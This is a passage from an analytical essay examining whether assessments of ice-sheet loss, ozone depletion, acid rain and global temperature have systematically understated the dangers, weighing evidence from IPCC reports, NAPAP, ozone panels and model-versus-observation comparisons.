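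They also found that other IPCC authors had published numbers without much agreement. For climate sensitivity, the 2007 report showed the full spread of divergent estimates, with probabilities. Working Group II, which covers impacts, gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in that range. So the IPCC's procedures did not force anyone to leave the number out, and a different group of scientists under the same rules might have published one.

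The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach consensus. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012) reprinted long extracts from the study and drew a different lesson. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticizes the IPCC, found no "shenanigans" by the scientists. In her view, the 2001 authors had been overconfident, and the 2007 authors failed to explain clearly what had changed and why. If she is right about 2001, omitting the number was partly an improvement, because the earlier one had implied more knowledge than anyone had.

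The 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, which covers assessments of acid rain and ozone as well as ice, puts more weight on consensus. A companion article in Scientific American describes "univocality", the need scientists feel to speak with one voice. Some fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others think that even a willing government needs a clear message. Many also think of facts as things all reasonable people agree on, so a report that airs disagreement may look like opinion to them. In ordinary academic life, by contrast, a scientist can win attention by contradicting a prominent colleague, and scientists seldom have to agree by a deadline.

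According to the book, this need was strong in the West Antarctic debate. Some experts thought the ice sheet might disintegrate fairly soon, some thought the danger was remote, and some thought the data did not support any short-term estimate. All agreed that if the ice did not go soon, it would probably go in the long run. The group therefore reported a risk that was not imminent.

That account doesn't fit easily with the 2012 study, although Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer worked on both. According to the study, the 2007 report gave no long-run prediction for West Antarctica either, and none of the interviewees mentioned pressure to agree. The two accounts are partly compatible, because scientists may feel they ought to speak with one voice even when nobody presses them to. But when scientists report no such pressure, it is hard to tell whether they felt it or honestly judged the evidence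 too weak to support a number.

The book also found no reason to doubt that assessments accurately reflect the views of the expert community. If they do, some of the understatement the book describes must come from what most experts believe, and better procedures would not remove that part.

The case is also weak support for the idea that groups are more cautious than individuals. Brysse and colleagues compare the IPCC's range with estimates that several scientists published soon afterward, which ran as high as two meters. But these scientists had newer research, and the highest of several individual estimates will usually exceed a figure that a whole group accepts. It would be fairer to ask the members of a writing team for their own estimates before they meet, and then compare those with the team's figure.

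The critics' remedies are fairly modest. *Discerning Experts* recommends that scientists stop treating consensus as a goal of an assessment, acknowledge substantive disagreements, and explain the reasons for them. In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed more short reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams, with a full consensus assessment no more than once a decade. Oppenheimer told Peck that he fully expected skeptics to exploit open disagreement, but thought the public case for climate change was by then strong enough to withstand it.

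### What "no consensus" does to a number

What a group reports about an extreme risk can depend heavily on how it combines its members' views. In an invented example, eight of ten experts put the chance of some disaster this century at 2%, and two put it at 30%. The mean of their estimates is 7.6% and the median is 2%. If the group decides that it has no consensus, it may publish no number, and some readers will take that as zero.

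Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a government could prevent it for $5 billion. If the government uses the mean, the expected loss is $7.6 billion, so prevention is worth the money. If it uses the median, the expected loss is $2 billion, so prevention isn't worth the money. If it has no number, it may never do the calculation.

The mean is not always a better estimate than the median. The two worried experts account for 6 of its 7.6 percentage points, so if they have misread the data, the median will be closer to the truth. But they may be the only two who have studied the process that could cause the disaster, and then a report that gives only the median would leave out the most valuable opinion in the group. Structured methods exist for pooling such judgments, but a government would already learn a good deal from a report that printed both estimates and the reasons for them.

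The IPCC's likelihood terms would hide much of this split. "Very unlikely" (at most 10%) fits both the mean and the median. The narrowest standard term all ten experts could accept is "unlikely" (at most 33%), so requiring unanimity here makes the statement vaguer rather than milder. Understatement is more likely when a group has to choose a range or a single number, particularly if the possible outcomes extend much further in the bad direction than in the good one, as they do for ice sheets.

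### Do the summaries tone the science down?

The ice-sheet case is one decision in one report. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) looked for a pattern across all six rounds of IPCC reports, from 1990 to 2023. They used language models to compare claims in the Technical Summary with matching claims in the Summary for Policymakers, and to compare claims in the Summary for Policymakers with coverage in ten American and British news outlets. The models scored about 114,000 pairs of claims in total.

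Both the Summaries for Policymakers and the news coverage leaned toward the severe end of their source. The summaries stayed within the ranges the IPCC had accepted. The lean came mainly from emphasizing the higher figures in those ranges, and hardly any of it came from selecting worst-case emissions scenarios.

Roger Pielke Jr. reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that three language models from different companies scored each claim against its source, from −2 (much milder) to +2 (much more severe). Between the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers, claims became more severe by an average of 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the report. A 13% shift is about a quarter of a point, which would result if a quarter of the claims moved up one step and the rest stayed the same. News coverage added another 5% to 9%. All three models found a shift in the same direction,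 although Google's gave lower scores than the other two.

Pielke, a political scientist, concludes that the study "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. Brysse and colleagues did not argue that scientists do this on purpose. But the result does count against one version of the least-drama claim, that the summaries are milder than the reports behind them, because Galiani and colleagues find the reverse in every round. It also casts doubt on the proposed cause, because lead authors help write the summaries, and if they were strongly averse to drama, one would expect them to favor the lower figures.

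The study does not test whether the ranges were right. Suppose the technical range for sea level rise is 0.18 to 0.59 meters, and the summary gives only "up to 0.59 meters". A language model would score this as a shift toward severity, but if faster ice flow could raise the sea by a meter, the summary would still understate the danger. According to Pielke, the largest shift was in the 2007 round, whose sea level table left out rapid changes in ice flow. If a summary omitted a danger altogether, the score presumably would not change, because there would be no matching claim to compare.

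Pielke acknowledges that the study covers only two steps in a longer chain, which runs from the choice of emissions scenarios to the newspaper story. He believes researchers exaggerate the danger further in the earlier steps by relying too much on extreme scenarios. Brysse and colleagues believe scientists understate the danger before the summary is drafted. The scores cannot be used to determine who is right, because the models took the Technical Summary as their baseline.

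Herrando-Pérez and colleagues studied the language of certainty instead of the size of the effects. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical-science volume of the 2013 report. The average confidence was medium. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood ratings were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest and weakest categories did not exceed 8% of the terms in any part of the volume. They call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate.

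The two studies are compatible, because a writer can stress the top of a range and still attach only medium confidence to it. But the count is weaker evidence of understatement than its authors suggest. Scientists can be sure that people are warming the planet and unsure about rainfall in a particular region, and the volume contains far more findings like the one about rainfall. The count also treats "very likely" and "very unlikely" as equally certain, whether the finding is alarming or reassuring.

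A low average confidence may even be a good sign. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (ConservationBytes, 2019), the researchers' own summary of their work, notes that the IPCC encourages authors to report uncertain findings that could have important consequences. Authors who follow this advice will include more extreme possibilities, which will lower the report's average confidence. To show that the wording was too cautious, one would have to check how often findings rated "likely" turned out to be true. If nearly all of them did, the authors should have used a stronger word.

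## Did assessments of ozone depletion and acid rain understate the damage?

Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson, who co-wrote the 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, reported in Scientific American that assessments of ozone depletion and acid rain had underestimated the damage, as they had also seen in the ice-sheet debate. Both problems are old enough for scientists to know roughly how bad they were. The reasons the early estimates were wrong are also well documented, which matters because the least-drama claim is about why scientists underestimate.

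Scientists who understate a danger may be holding back something they suspect. Or they may not know about the process that causes most of the harm, in which case their estimate will be too low without any bias in judgment. In an intermediate case, they know of a possible process but have no good measurements of it and leave it out of their estimate. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at what the scientists knew when they wrote.

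### Four ozone estimates in eight years

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine monoxide, and a free oxygen atom can then release the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way, so a few parts per billion are enough to cause significant ozone loss.

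Governments wanted to know how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences gave four estimates between 1976 and 1984. *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* (Resources) reports the first, *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) the second, and *Ozone less endangered* (The Christian Science Monitor) the last two.

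| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2% to 20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates moved mainly because chemists kept revising the reaction rates in their models. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, a signed appendix to the 1982 report, the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone attributed the fall after 1979 to new laboratory work that had changed the rates of several reactions involving hydrogen and nitrogen compounds. He wrote that the models themselves had not changed conceptually since before anyone suspected CFCs. He thought the remaining errors could go in either direction and expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

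This does not look like aversion to drama, since a committee that avoided alarming numbers would hardly have more than doubled the estimate in 1979. Chemists may have looked harder for mistakes in the high estimates than in the low ones, as one would expect from Freudenburg and Muselli's argument about one-sided criticism. But the new rates also brought the models closer to measurements of chlorine monoxide below 30 kilometers, which is a good reason to adopt them.

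The first committee told the government that some regulation would almost certainly be needed, but that waiting two years for better data would do little harm. It calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would never change the amount of ozone by more than a sixth of a percentage point. Federal agencies still began to announce phase-outs within a month, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. When the estimate fell to 2% to 4% in 1984, The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the country had acted "more out of fear than foresight".

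### The missing chemistry

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped sharply in spring. Their figures for 1980–84 were 5% to 30% below those for 1957–73, depending on the season. By 1987 the spring loss over Antarctica exceeded 50%.

No assessment had predicted anything like the Antarctic ozone hole. Models predicted that most ozone destruction would occur at an altitude of about 40 kilometers, because free oxygen atoms, which complete the chlorine cycle, are plentiful there and scarce lower down. Since there is little ozone at that height, scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). The Antarctic loss was instead greatest between 15 and 20 kilometers, where up to 95% of the ozone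 disappeared.

The explanation was the chemistry on polar cloud particles, the same process that worried NASA's Arctic team in 1992. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the two main compounds that hold the chlorine, hardly react with each other as gases but react quickly on the surface of a particle. By spring there is so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules combine in pairs. Sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine, so the cycle that destroys ozone no longer needs free oxygen atoms.

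Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and an expedition to Antarctica in 1987 found strong evidence for them. But an international assessment written in 1985 shows that chemists already had part of the answer, so this does not look like a simple case of ignorance.

The assessment's chapter on predictions, *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, lists the reaction between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride. Laboratory workers had found it very slow in the gas phase but fast on the walls of their equipment. The panel thought it quite conceivable that such reactions also took place on droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere. Nobody had measured how fast they would occur there, so the panel left them out of the models and could not estimate how much error the omission might cause.

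The panel gave the same treatment to a different idea, that sodium from meteors might release chlorine higher up, so it seems to have applied a general rule against unproven chemistry. But the sodium reactions and the chlorine nitrate reaction would both have freed chlorine, which pointed toward more ozone loss. A rule that is neutral in principle can bias an estimate if most of what it excludes would shift the estimate in the same direction. The panel could have told readers that the two main candidates for missing chemistry would probably increase ozone loss, even without quantifying them.

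That would not have predicted the ozone hole. The panel was thinking of sulfuric acid droplets, which are found worldwide, not the polar clouds that turned out to matter, because nobody had yet connected those clouds with chlorine. Most of the error therefore came from missing knowledge, and a bolder panel would have made roughly the same mistake.

The panel's treatment of the discovery fits the least-drama claim better. Farman's paper appeared while the panel was finishing its work. Johnston and colleagues gave it one paragraph, which acknowledged that the measured losses were much larger than those in the models, one of which put the polar loss at only 2% to 3%. They judged it "premature" to do more than note the paper with great interest and recommend that others study it. None of the eleven numbered conclusions at the end of the chapter mentions the finding, even though the measured losses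 were about ten times those in the models.

The panel had good reason not to rebuild the models around one new paper, but it could have mentioned the paper in the conclusions without sacrificing scientific rigor. Lack of time may explain the omission just as well as reticence does.

The chapter also shows signs of overconfidence. In the introduction, the panel hoped that "omission of critical steps is now less likely". It later wrote that uncertainty from unknown chemistry "cannot be quantified", and put the possible uncertainty from known sources at a factor of four. It expected that, as the models matured, the main uncertainty would probably be future levels of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide. An assessor can believe all this without disliking drama. People often find it hard to allow for things they have not thought of, though assessors in this field had less excuse, because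 estimates had swung by a factor of four or more in a decade.

To test the uncertainty in reaction rates, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran its model with 100 random combinations of plausible rates. The group discarded two runs that produced extremely large changes in ozone, to keep them from dominating the statistics. Those runs also had far less reactive nitrogen than anyone had measured, which was a sound reason to distrust them. But a shortage of nitrogen compounds is also one of the conditions that allow chlorine to destroy so much ozone over Antarctica. Even so, the runs did not forecast the ozone hole, because the model treated the atmosphere as a single column and had no cloud chemistry.

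### Did NASA's software throw the hole away?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had measured ozone since 1978. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, concluded on the blog RealClimate that a popular story about its data was only partly true. In that story, the satellite's software rejected the low Antarctic readings as errors, so nobody noticed them until Farman published. Schmidt had told the story himself before looking for its source.

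The software did flag very low values. It compared the satellite's readings with 21 standard ozone profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at sea-level pressure.) The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The cutoff at the low end was 180 units.

But the NASA scientists noticed the flags. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write that the team found the problem within hours and analyzed it within days. Slow computers and a backlog had delayed processing of the October 1983 measurements by months. When the team got to them in the summer of 1984, it first suspected the aging satellite, then ruled that out and looked for measurements from the ground. The South Pole station had reported normal ozone, about 300 units, but its readings later turned out to be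 wrong because the operators had used the wrong channels on the instrument. Correct data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

Farman gave a different account in an oral history quoted in the comments on Schmidt's post, saying that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. He was not at NASA, though. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team, but the conference summary, which predates Farman's paper by five months, supports their account.

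Poor communication hindered detection of the ozone loss more than the software did. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a center in Virginia that measured ozone with balloons and rockets and did not help run the satellite instruments. The satellite team checked its data against an international archive that did not include the Halley readings. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference, but few people paid attention.

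None of this shows that anyone feared sounding alarmist. The scientists treated a surprising result as a probable error, as any competent operator of a satellite past its design life would. Their software flagged readings that were too high as well as those that were too low. To call this an example of least drama, one would need to show that they would have checked an equally odd but reassuring result less carefully.

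### The Montreal Protocol and the 1988 reassessment

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, when some scientists still attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to air movements or the solar cycle. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the protocol originally required a 50% cut in five major ozone-depleting substances by 1999, measured from 1986 levels. Negotiators agreed to halve production based on projections, before the best evidence of harm came in. The expedition that pointed to chlorine finished in October, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

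The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA organized with several other agencies in 1986, reported in March 1988. More than 100 scientists took part, and they reanalyzed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of only reviewing published papers. Watson, Albritton and colleagues, in the *Introduction* to the panel's report, found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural cycles. In winter it had fallen by 2.3% to 6.2%, while the models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0%. The midpoint of the measured winter range is about three times the midpoint of the predicted one.

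This finding mattered because it concerned places where hundreds of millions of people live. The panel also concluded that human-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. That month the chemical company DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, but it reversed its position three weeks later.

The panel also rejected earlier reports, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year. Sunlight had degraded a plate on the instruments, and the correction for this in those reports was wrong, which made the loss look too large. Watson and colleagues compared the satellite readings with ground stations and found a fall of 2% to 3% over seven years, part of which they attributed to the declining solar cycle. A preference for less dramatic conclusions could explain this correction, but the panel also announced that winter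 losses were well above those in the models. Reporting both findings suggests that the scientists followed the data.

Later agreements turned the 50% cut into a near-total phase-out. The hole still opens every spring, but according to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

The ozone assessments missed the worst of the damage. Scientists' reticence explains little of that, except in how the 1985 panel handled Farman's paper.

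### Acid rain and the choice of a threshold

Acid rain is a better example of biased judgment, although the scientists were not mainly to blame. Power stations and vehicles release sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form acids in the air that fall with rain, snow or dust. Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to study how acid rain affected lakes, forests, crops and buildings. The program ran for ten years and cost more than half a billion dollars.

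NAPAP published an interim assessment in September 1987, two years late. Its director, J. Laurence Kulp, was a geochemist who had come from the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The reassuring executive summary described few lakes as acidic and forecast little further change over the next few decades if pollution stayed about the same. Canada, which received much of the pollution, was furious, and its environment minister called the report "voodoo science".

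Much of the argument was about the threshold for calling a lake acidic. Acidity is measured on the pH scale, where lower numbers are more acidic and each whole step is a factor of ten. The interim assessment counted a lake as acidic if its pH was below 5.0. At that level most sport fish are severely harmed or gone, but some sensitive fish and the small animals they eat begin to suffer nearer to 6.0. In the Adirondack Mountains of New York, which had some of the worst damage, a federal survey found that roughly a tenth of the lakes were below 5.0 and roughly a quarter were below 6.0. Using 6.0 as the threshold would therefore have more than doubled the apparent damage, based on the same measurements.

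The survey also left out lakes smaller than four hectares, which tend to be more acidic. A separate survey of the Adirondacks, which included many small ponds, found about a quarter of them at or below pH 5.

One defense of the lower threshold is that some lakes are naturally acidic because of the plants and soils around them, so a higher threshold would count more lakes unaffected by pollution. But NAPAP had the data to give the numbers for both pH 5.0 and pH 6.0 in its summary, which would have let readers judge for themselves.

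This is probably the clearest understatement in either case, and it came from the person in charge of the summary. The Reagan administration, which opposed new controls on sulfur, chose Kulp to run the program. Scientists inside and outside the program complained that his summary was milder than the chapters behind it, and he resigned soon after it came out. Ignorance does not explain the understatement, and scientific culture does not explain it well, because many of the scientists wanted a more alarming text.

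### What NAPAP found in 1990, and what came later

James Mahoney, who succeeded Kulp, gave the program's final reports a more conventional scientific review. The findings released in 1990 used a different test of acidity, which was whether a lake had any capacity left to neutralize acid. By that test, about 4% of the lakes and 3% of the streams in the surveyed regions were acidic. Pollution was the main cause in about three-quarters of the acidic lakes and just under half of the acidic streams. In the Adirondacks, about 14% of the lakes were acidic. NAPAP found that acid rain had not caused a general decline of American forests but had probably harmed red spruce high in the eastern mountains.

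People who thought the danger had been exaggerated welcomed these results. They had a point, because some warnings around 1980 had described widespread ruin of lakes and forests. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the autumn of 1990 without waiting for the integrated assessment. The amendments required annual sulfur dioxide emissions to fall by 10 million tons from 1980 levels. NAPAP published its full report the following year.

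Evidence from the 1990s again made the damage look worse. Researchers at Hubbard Brook, an experimental forest in New Hampshire, had been measuring the chemicals that entered in rain and left in streams since 1963. In 1996 Gene Likens, Charles Driscoll and Donald Buso reported in *Science* that acid rain had washed large amounts of calcium out of the soil. Calcium neutralizes acid, and trees need it to grow. With less calcium in the soil, the streams stayed acidic even though sulfur pollution had been falling for years. The speed of recovery therefore depended on how quickly weathering rocks could replace the calcium, which may take decades.

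An experiment later supported the explanation. In 1999 researchers spread a calcium mineral by helicopter over a small watershed at Hubbard Brook. Over the next 15 years, the trees there grew more than those in an untreated watershed nearby. Other scientists found that acid also leaches calcium from red spruce needles, which makes them more likely to freeze in winter.

In 2001 Driscoll and colleagues estimated that 41% of Adirondack lakes were either always acidic or at risk of becoming so for short periods, such as during snowmelt. That is about three times NAPAP's 14%, but the figures are not directly comparable because NAPAP counted lakes that were acidic when sampled, mostly in autumn, whereas most of the 41% were lakes at risk of short acidic periods. The broader count is a better measure of the danger because even a short pulse of acid can kill young fish.

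The calcium problem is mainly a case of missing data. Scientists had suggested in the 1970s and 1980s that acid rain might strip nutrients from soil, and NAPAP treated this as a possible long-term risk. But the yearly losses were small compared with what the soil held, and only a few places had records long enough to detect them. NAPAP's scientists can be faulted if they let readers take "no general decline" to mean that forests were safe, but hardly for lacking another decade of measurements.

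Since then American power stations have cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by more than 90%. Soils in parts of the northeastern United States and eastern Canada have begun to recover, and so has red spruce, though slowly.

### The German forests that did not die

In West Germany, scientists studying the same pollutants overstated the danger instead. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had shown that acid could release aluminum in forest soils, and he believed the aluminum was killing roots. In 1981 he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the first large forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved. Other forest scientists gave similar warnings, and the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered everyday German.

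Official surveys appeared to confirm the danger. They classed about 8% of West Germany's forest as damaged in 1982, 34% in 1983 and 50% in 1984. A disease spreading at this rate would have destroyed the forests within a few years.

The forests survived, although trees died over large areas in the mountains along the Czech border, where brown-coal power stations produced extreme concentrations of sulfur dioxide. Elsewhere most of the trees classed as damaged lived, and in the 1990s researchers found that many European forests were growing faster than before. In 2003 the German minister responsible for forests declared that the decline had stopped.

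The warning itself helped protect the forests. In 1983 West Germany ordered large power stations to clean their exhaust gases, and its sulfur emissions fell steeply over the rest of the decade. Foresters also spread lime to neutralize the soil. But Ulrich had said that the forests would die within five years and that it was too late to save them. Most of the power-station cuts came too near the end of that period, or after it, to explain why the forests were still standing. Nobody could confidently call him wrong if he had said only that the forests would eventually die unless pollution fell.

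The surveys were misleading for a simpler reason. Observers estimated from the ground how much of each tree's foliage was missing, and counted a tree as damaged if it had lost more than about a tenth. Nobody had good records of how thin a healthy crown could become after a drought or a heavy seed crop. The first surveys also used different methods, so the jump from 8% to 50% was partly due to a change in how people counted. As with the American lakes, the results depended heavily on a threshold, but this one made the damage look larger.

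Ulrich and his colleagues did not err on the side of least drama, but they were individual scientists talking to journalists, and the least-drama claim is mainly about assessments. The West German government's environmental advisers were more guarded about the cause in their 1983 report. That difference fits the idea that groups are more cautious than individuals, and in this case the caution was justified.

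Missing knowledge also contributed to the German error. Nitrogen in the polluted air fertilizes trees, which was probably one reason they grew faster. Ulrich understood how acid could harm the soil, but he and others underestimated what was helping the forests withstand it. An unknown process leads scientists to underestimate a danger when it adds to the harm, as the cloud chemistry did, and to overestimate the danger when it offsets the harm.

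## Have projections of global temperature been too low?

Climate scientists have published numerical projections of global temperature since the 1970s, and several groups now measure it every month. Few other climate variables have as many forecasts to check. If scientists generally lean toward milder conclusions, their temperature projections should tend to be too low.

### The 1990 report

In 1990 the IPCC predicted that under "business as usual" the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade during the 21st century, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C for most of the time since then. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) calculated that the 1990 projection implied 1°C of warming between 1970 and 2016, compared with the 0.85°C that occurred.

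The IPCC had assumed that people would emit more greenhouse gas than they did. Its scenario put carbon dioxide at 418 parts per million in 2016, when the actual figure was 404. It also had CFCs and related gases growing quickly, but governments restricted these under the Montreal Protocol. According to Hausfather and colleagues, radiative forcing rose 55% faster in the projection than in reality. If warming is proportional to forcing, dividing 0.3°C by 1.55 gives about 0.19°C per decade. This is only a rough check, because 0.3°C was an average over a century, but it suggests that the excess forcing explains nearly all of the gap. The report's best estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.5°C, a little below today's 3°C, so the IPCC did not overshoot by assuming an unusually sensitive climate.

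People still cite the 1990 report as an example of complacency. In 2019 the journalist Eugene Linden wrote in the New York Times that, according to the report, climate change would arrive "at a stately pace". His article, headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", quoted the Scientific American piece by Oreskes and her co-authors on underestimation. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects climate scientists' reviews of the article, which they gave a negative credibility score. Alexis Berg of Harvard called the "stately pace" claim false, quoting the 0.3°C figure, and said that overall warming had gone essentially as projected. Summer Praetorius, a geologist, objected that Linden had counted particular heat waves and hurricanes as failed predictions, although nobody can forecast such events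 decades ahead.

The reviewers were right about temperature, at least as of 2019. But much of Linden's case was about polar ice, and Berg agreed that some changes there had come faster than scientists first expected. Lauren Simkins, who studies ice sheets, found most of the article's science accurate. Science Feedback has also reviewed the opposite complaint, that the IPCC's models predict far too much warming. In that review, Hausfather said the models showed warming of 0.2°C per decade since 1970, compared with around 0.18°C in NASA's measurements.

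### Correcting a projection for the forcing

James Hansen's 1988 projections show how the correction works. Hansen called the middle of his three scenarios, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. Critics have often cited it as an example of alarmism, and it overestimated the warming after 1988 by about 54%. But its forcing also rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and CFC-type gases.

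Hausfather and colleagues compare a model with the world by calculating how much each warms for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square meter, from doubling carbon dioxide. The answer is therefore the warming expected around the time carbon dioxide doubles, before the oceans have finished warming in response.

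Suppose, in round numbers, that the world warmed by 0.50°C while forcing rose by 1.00 watt per square meter. The world's implied response is 3.7 × 0.50 ÷ 1.00, or 1.85°C. Scenario B would have projected 54% more warming (0.77°C) from 27% more forcing (1.27 watts), so the model's implied response is 3.7 × 0.77 ÷ 1.27, or about 2.24°C. The gap between model and world shrinks from 54% to 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The model's climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, which is high by current standards, probably explains some of the remaining gap.

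The correction can also vindicate a projection that looks too low. One of Hansen's 1981 scenarios projected less warming than occurred, but its implied response to forcing matches the observations. In other cases, the correction shows that a projection was right by luck. Several models from the early 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly canceled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

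The corrected comparison is fairer to the scientists, but a government that planned for 0.3°C per decade would still have planned for too much warming.

### The record to 2016

Hausfather's 2017 comparison covers five IPCC reports.

| IPCC report | Period tested | Projected rate of warming compared with observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1970–2016 | 17% too high |
| 1995 | 1990–2016 | 28% too low |
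| 2001 | 1970–2016 | 14% too low |
| 2007 | 1970–2016 | 8% too high |
| 2013 | 1970–2016 | 16% too high |

Three reports projected too much warming and two projected too little, so there is no sign that they tended to understate it. The larger study by Hausfather and colleagues also found no evidence of a systematic error in either direction. Of the seven projections that missed before any correction, four were too warm and three were too cool. Three still missed after the correction, two because the model responded too strongly and one because it responded too weakly.

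The percentages in the table somewhat understate the models' errors because four of the five tests start in 1970, decades before the reports came out. Those tests include years for which modelers already knew roughly how much the world had warmed. Scenario B, for example, is about 30% too warm if the test starts in 1970, but 54% too warm if it starts in 1988.

A mismatch in measurements also makes the models look hotter than they are. Models usually report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature for the oceans, and water warms a little more slowly than air. When Hausfather used the same measure for both, the 2013 report's excess fell from 16% to 9%.

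### How the verdict changed with the date

In 2007 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared carbon dioxide, temperature and sea level since 1990 with the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report. The world had warmed by 0.33°C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range. They suggested three possible reasons: natural variability, less cooling from air pollution than expected, or a climate more sensitive than in the models. They warned that 16 years was too short to tell which was right.

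A year later Roger Pielke Jr. compared observed temperature and sea level with the projections in all four reports the IPCC had published by then. He found that the 1990 report had projected too much warming and that the later, lower projections were closer to the observations. In their 2013 paper, Brysse and colleagues used both this comparison and Rahmstorf's, which had tested only one report and made scientists look slightly too cautious about temperature.

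By 2013 people were asking whether projections had been too high, because warming had supposedly paused after 1998. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) say in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* that the slowdown was never statistically significant. Part of it appeared because researchers had not fully allowed for a shift from ships to buoys in measuring sea temperature. The part due to natural variability largely vanished in the following years.

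The IPCC's 1995 report shows how much a few years can matter. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate skeptics, tested its projection against the years 1990 to 2012 and found a close match, with 0.14°C per decade projected and 0.15°C observed. Hausfather tested the same report four years later and found it 28% too low. Those four years included the strong El Niño of 2015–16. (El Niño is the warm phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, which releases heat from the ocean and raises global temperature for a year or so.)

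The next generation of models, which modelers ran around 2020 for the IPCC's 2021 report, seemed to overstate warming. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), Hausfather calculates that on average they showed about 25% faster warming since 1970 than was observed. The cause was a group of "hot models", some of which had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC combined the models with other evidence instead of using their plain average, and published lower projections, close to those of the previous generation. In 2022 Hausfather and several colleagues urged other researchers to screen out the hot models.

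The assessors replaced an alarming number with a milder one, as the least drama argument would predict, but they had a good reason, because the hot models had overestimated past warming. The decision would be evidence of bias if the assessors would have kept a group of models that ran too cool by the same amount, and nothing suggests that they would have.

2023 and 2024 were the two hottest years on record at the time. Over the 15 years to 2025, the world warmed at about 0.4°C per decade. Hausfather found that this rate was further above the 2013 report's models than the slowdown had been below them in 2012. For trends starting in about 2008 or later, observed warming is above the range containing 90% of those models' results. The newest models, including the hot ones, have done better over the past two decades, but the older models still do better over the whole period since 1970.

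### The dispute over Hansen's estimate

In 2025 Hansen and colleagues argued that the IPCC underestimates both climate sensitivity and the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Many of them come from burning coal and oil. Nobody knows precisely how much aerosols cool the planet, and Hansen thinks this uncertainty has hidden the underestimate of climate sensitivity.

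Suppose, for illustration, that greenhouse gases exert a forcing of 3.5 watts per square meter and aerosols offset 1.0 of it. The net forcing is 2.5 watts. If the world warms by 0.5°C per watt, it will have warmed by 1.25°C. Now suppose aerosols offset 1.5 watts and the world warms by 0.625°C per watt. The net forcing is only 2.0 watts, but the warming is again 1.25°C. Scientists could not tell from past temperatures which case was true. But if people stopped emitting aerosols, warming would eventually reach 1.75°C in the first case and about 2.2°C in the second.

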